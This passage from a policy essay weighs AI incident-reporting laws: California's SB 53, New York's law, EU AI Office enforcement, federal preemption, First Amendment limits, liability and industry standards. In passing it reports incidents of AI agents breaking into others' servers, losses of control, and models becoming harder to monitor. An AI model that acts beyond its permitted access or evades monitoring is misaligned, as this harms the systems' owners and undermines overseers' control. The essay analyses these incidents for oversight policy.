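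In September the group accused OpenAI again, claiming that the company had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the claim is right, SB 53 handles this kind of breach best, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

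California's biggest case relies on older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that California was not the first state to subpoena the company. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

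The suit supports both sides of the dispute over new laws. A state could act against a developer without an AI statute, which favours those who think existing law is enough. But it acted four months after the breach, on an incident that the victim had already made public. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now calls it a mistake that the law did not cover the breach. In November 2025 he had said he had no plans to update the law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight two days after the suit.

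The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the agents' break-ins as the first real test of the rules.

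The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. American state officials have no comparable power under SB 53 to ask such questions routinely. But in late November the Commission was still gathering information. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urged it to be ready to evaluate models, fine companies and remove models from the market.

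### Who reads the reports

Incident reports do little good unless someone reads them. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York's will go to the new office inside its financial regulator. Ziosi and coauthors, writing for Carnegie, see how California sorts these reports as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

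California has started to hire, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Europe is further behind at the national level. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for AI supervision, but only eight had done so by March 2026. This delay affects rules for AI used in areas such as hiring and medicine more than it affects frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

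Software security shows that when problems become easy to find but remain hard to fix, many can go unfixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI models have found. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have fixed others that the ledger does not show, but the gap is so large that better record-keeping would probably not close it.

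The comparison is imperfect because many of those maintainers are volunteers, whereas a frontier developer can afford to fix its own test environment. The number of AI incidents may also be manageable. Suppose that five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, about the number that OpenAI admitted to, and that an analyst needed two weeks to study each one. Each analyst could finish about 25 a year, so the office would need 16. A state the size of California can pay for that many, though it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

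More staff would not solve every problem, because an office that can only read reports can tell whether a developer filed one but not whether it is true. The open letter to EU leaders points out that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims.

### Who falls outside

Matias and Zhang argue that the computing thresholds in the American state laws cannot account for agents, because the danger also depends on how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it. A modest model with permission to change a hospital's records could do more harm than a frontier model that only answers questions.

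| Who escapes | Why | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download | The developer cannot see what the copies do | Reports from hosting companies and large users |
| Small developers | They train below 10^26 operations | Criteria based on autonomy and tools |
| Foreign developers | A state may be unable to investigate them or collect a fine | Conditions on access to the market |
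| Businesses that use AI | The reporting duty rests on the developer | A reporting duty for the largest users |

Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the company that deploys an agent. They note that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly gained more than four million users.

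Those numbers are a good reason to worry about the gap, but also to leave part of it open. If 200,000 tools were in use and one in a hundred had a reportable incident each year, officials would receive 2,000 reports a year. At two weeks of work per report, they would need 80 analysts instead of 16. It would be more realistic to limit the duty to large organisations whose agents can move money, change records or control machinery, and to offer everyone else a voluntary form.

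Matias and Zhang also warn that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reporting cheaper and requiring strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They add that no standards yet exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, so reports from different companies may be hard to compare.

The duties are harder to enforce against foreign developers, especially those that publish their models' weights. The EU can threaten to close its market to them, but this gives it little leverage over a developer with no European customers and doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A reporting law could still require a hosting company or a large business user to report what a foreign model did on its computers.

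This limits what disclosure can achieve, but it is a poor reason to exempt the companies that a law can reach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose incidents are described earlier, all have American offices, lawyers and bank accounts.

### Preemption

State reporting laws could also be overturned. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". It directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that do not comply, according to the Public Press. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override these laws.

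The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from regulating frontier developers on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. States could still enforce their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for the AI they buy. Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on general law, so it would probably survive.

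This might be a good trade for supporters of disclosure, because the federal duty would require faster reporting than California's and cover more incidents. Unauthorised access to model weights, like loss of control, would count even if nobody got hurt. But the bill does not make preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down those duties and left the rest of the act in force, state laws would still be preempted and developers might have no reporting duty. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends preemption if the duties are struck down.

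### Free speech

Requiring a company to report something compels it to speak, which can raise a problem under the US First Amendment. xAI has sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to PPC Land, xAI argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny because the law compels speech based on its content. Under that test, the state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

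American courts are generally more willing to let governments make a business disclose plain facts than opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Defining hate speech involves a controversial judgement, whereas reporting the date on which an agent entered somebody else's server only requires stating a fact.

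A requirement to report incidents is easier to defend in court than many other disclosure requirements, at least if the reports cover only what happened. The state laws are weaker where they make a developer give its view of catastrophic risk, which is a prediction that experts dispute. Legislators could make the laws easier to defend by requiring only facts that staff can observe. Keeping reports confidential would help with xAI's complaint that disclosure exposes valuable secrets, but a court might still object to the compulsion itself.

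### Mandates that backfire

A law that survives a court challenge might still not be worthwhile. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that well-meant disclosure mandates "can backfire" and fail to produce useful information. He argued that sweeping requirements would burden developers and the businesses that use their models, and could expose them to lawsuits. He would prefer a focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

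Thierer is right that a sweeping mandate can overwhelm an agency. But SB 53's narrow trigger did not cover the Hugging Face breach, so a narrow mandate helps only if it covers the right events. Moran's bill is closer to Thierer's idea in one respect, because it would require developers to report specific dangerous capabilities.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that supports a national incident database, responded to the point about lawsuits. She argued that a company that took part in safety monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have documents showing that it acted reasonably. This argument is good for a company that acts on what it learns, but one that read about a flaw in a competitor's sandbox and left its own unchanged would have created evidence against itself. The threat of liability would then give it a reason to fix the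 sandbox.

Reporting could also help more careful companies. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Passengers trust airlines partly because the government counts accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

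A more suspicious objection is that leading developers support regulation because it hurts their rivals. OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 gives some grounds for this suspicion. In 2025 it lobbied against the bill, warning Newsom in a public letter that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A year later it asked California to make the law stricter. Darren Kimura of AI Squared sees no contradiction in thinking that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from competition and may also be necessary.

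The lobbying record only partly supports this suspicion, because AI companies seem to have tried at least as hard to weaken rules as to impose them on others. The Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied New York to bring its bill closer to California's weaker one. If large companies mainly wanted to burden their rivals, they would have pushed for expensive rules from the start. Anthropic gave Wiener's office "technical assistance" on SB 53 and later endorsed it.

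Legislators can judge a rule better by what it would cost a small competitor than by who supports it. Monitoring costs far more than filing reports, so those who worry about competition should look harder at OpenAI's monitoring proposal than at the reporting duty.

### Standards and lawsuits instead

Opponents of a reporting duty usually propose industry standards, liability or both.

| | Reporting duty | Industry standards | Lawsuits |
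|---|---|---|---|
| When it works | Soon after the developer detects an incident | Before an incident | Mostly after harm |
| Who must know about the incident | The developer | Nobody | The victim or the state |
| If a company refuses | The state can fine it | Usually nothing happens | A court can compel it |
| Main weakness | Hidden incidents | Companies can opt out | Victims who never find out, and harm too large to pay for |

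Like the voluntary federal guidance, industry standards are easy to revise and can prevent harm. SAFE, the voluntary exchange that several technology companies proposed in August, would also include reporting. But a competitor can save money by not taking part.

Plaintiffs can sue AI developers without anyone's permission. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, defective products and deceptive practices. In November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order rather than damages, so they are asking a judge for the kind of control over developers that legislatures have mostly declined to impose.

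Liability has a large advantage over SB 53's fines because damages can grow with the harm. A developer that might owe $500 million has a strong reason to spend $10 million on a better sandbox. Liability also doesn't require an official to decide in advance which safeguards are adequate.

However, damages, like fines, lose their deterrent effect when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway, and insurance may not cover the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that month that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

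Liability and standards also work better when somebody discloses incidents. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent can use a standard to learn what competent developers do, and the people who write the standard need to know how earlier safeguards failed. Victims need information even more. The two companies that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems could not have sued anyone until Anthropic told them.
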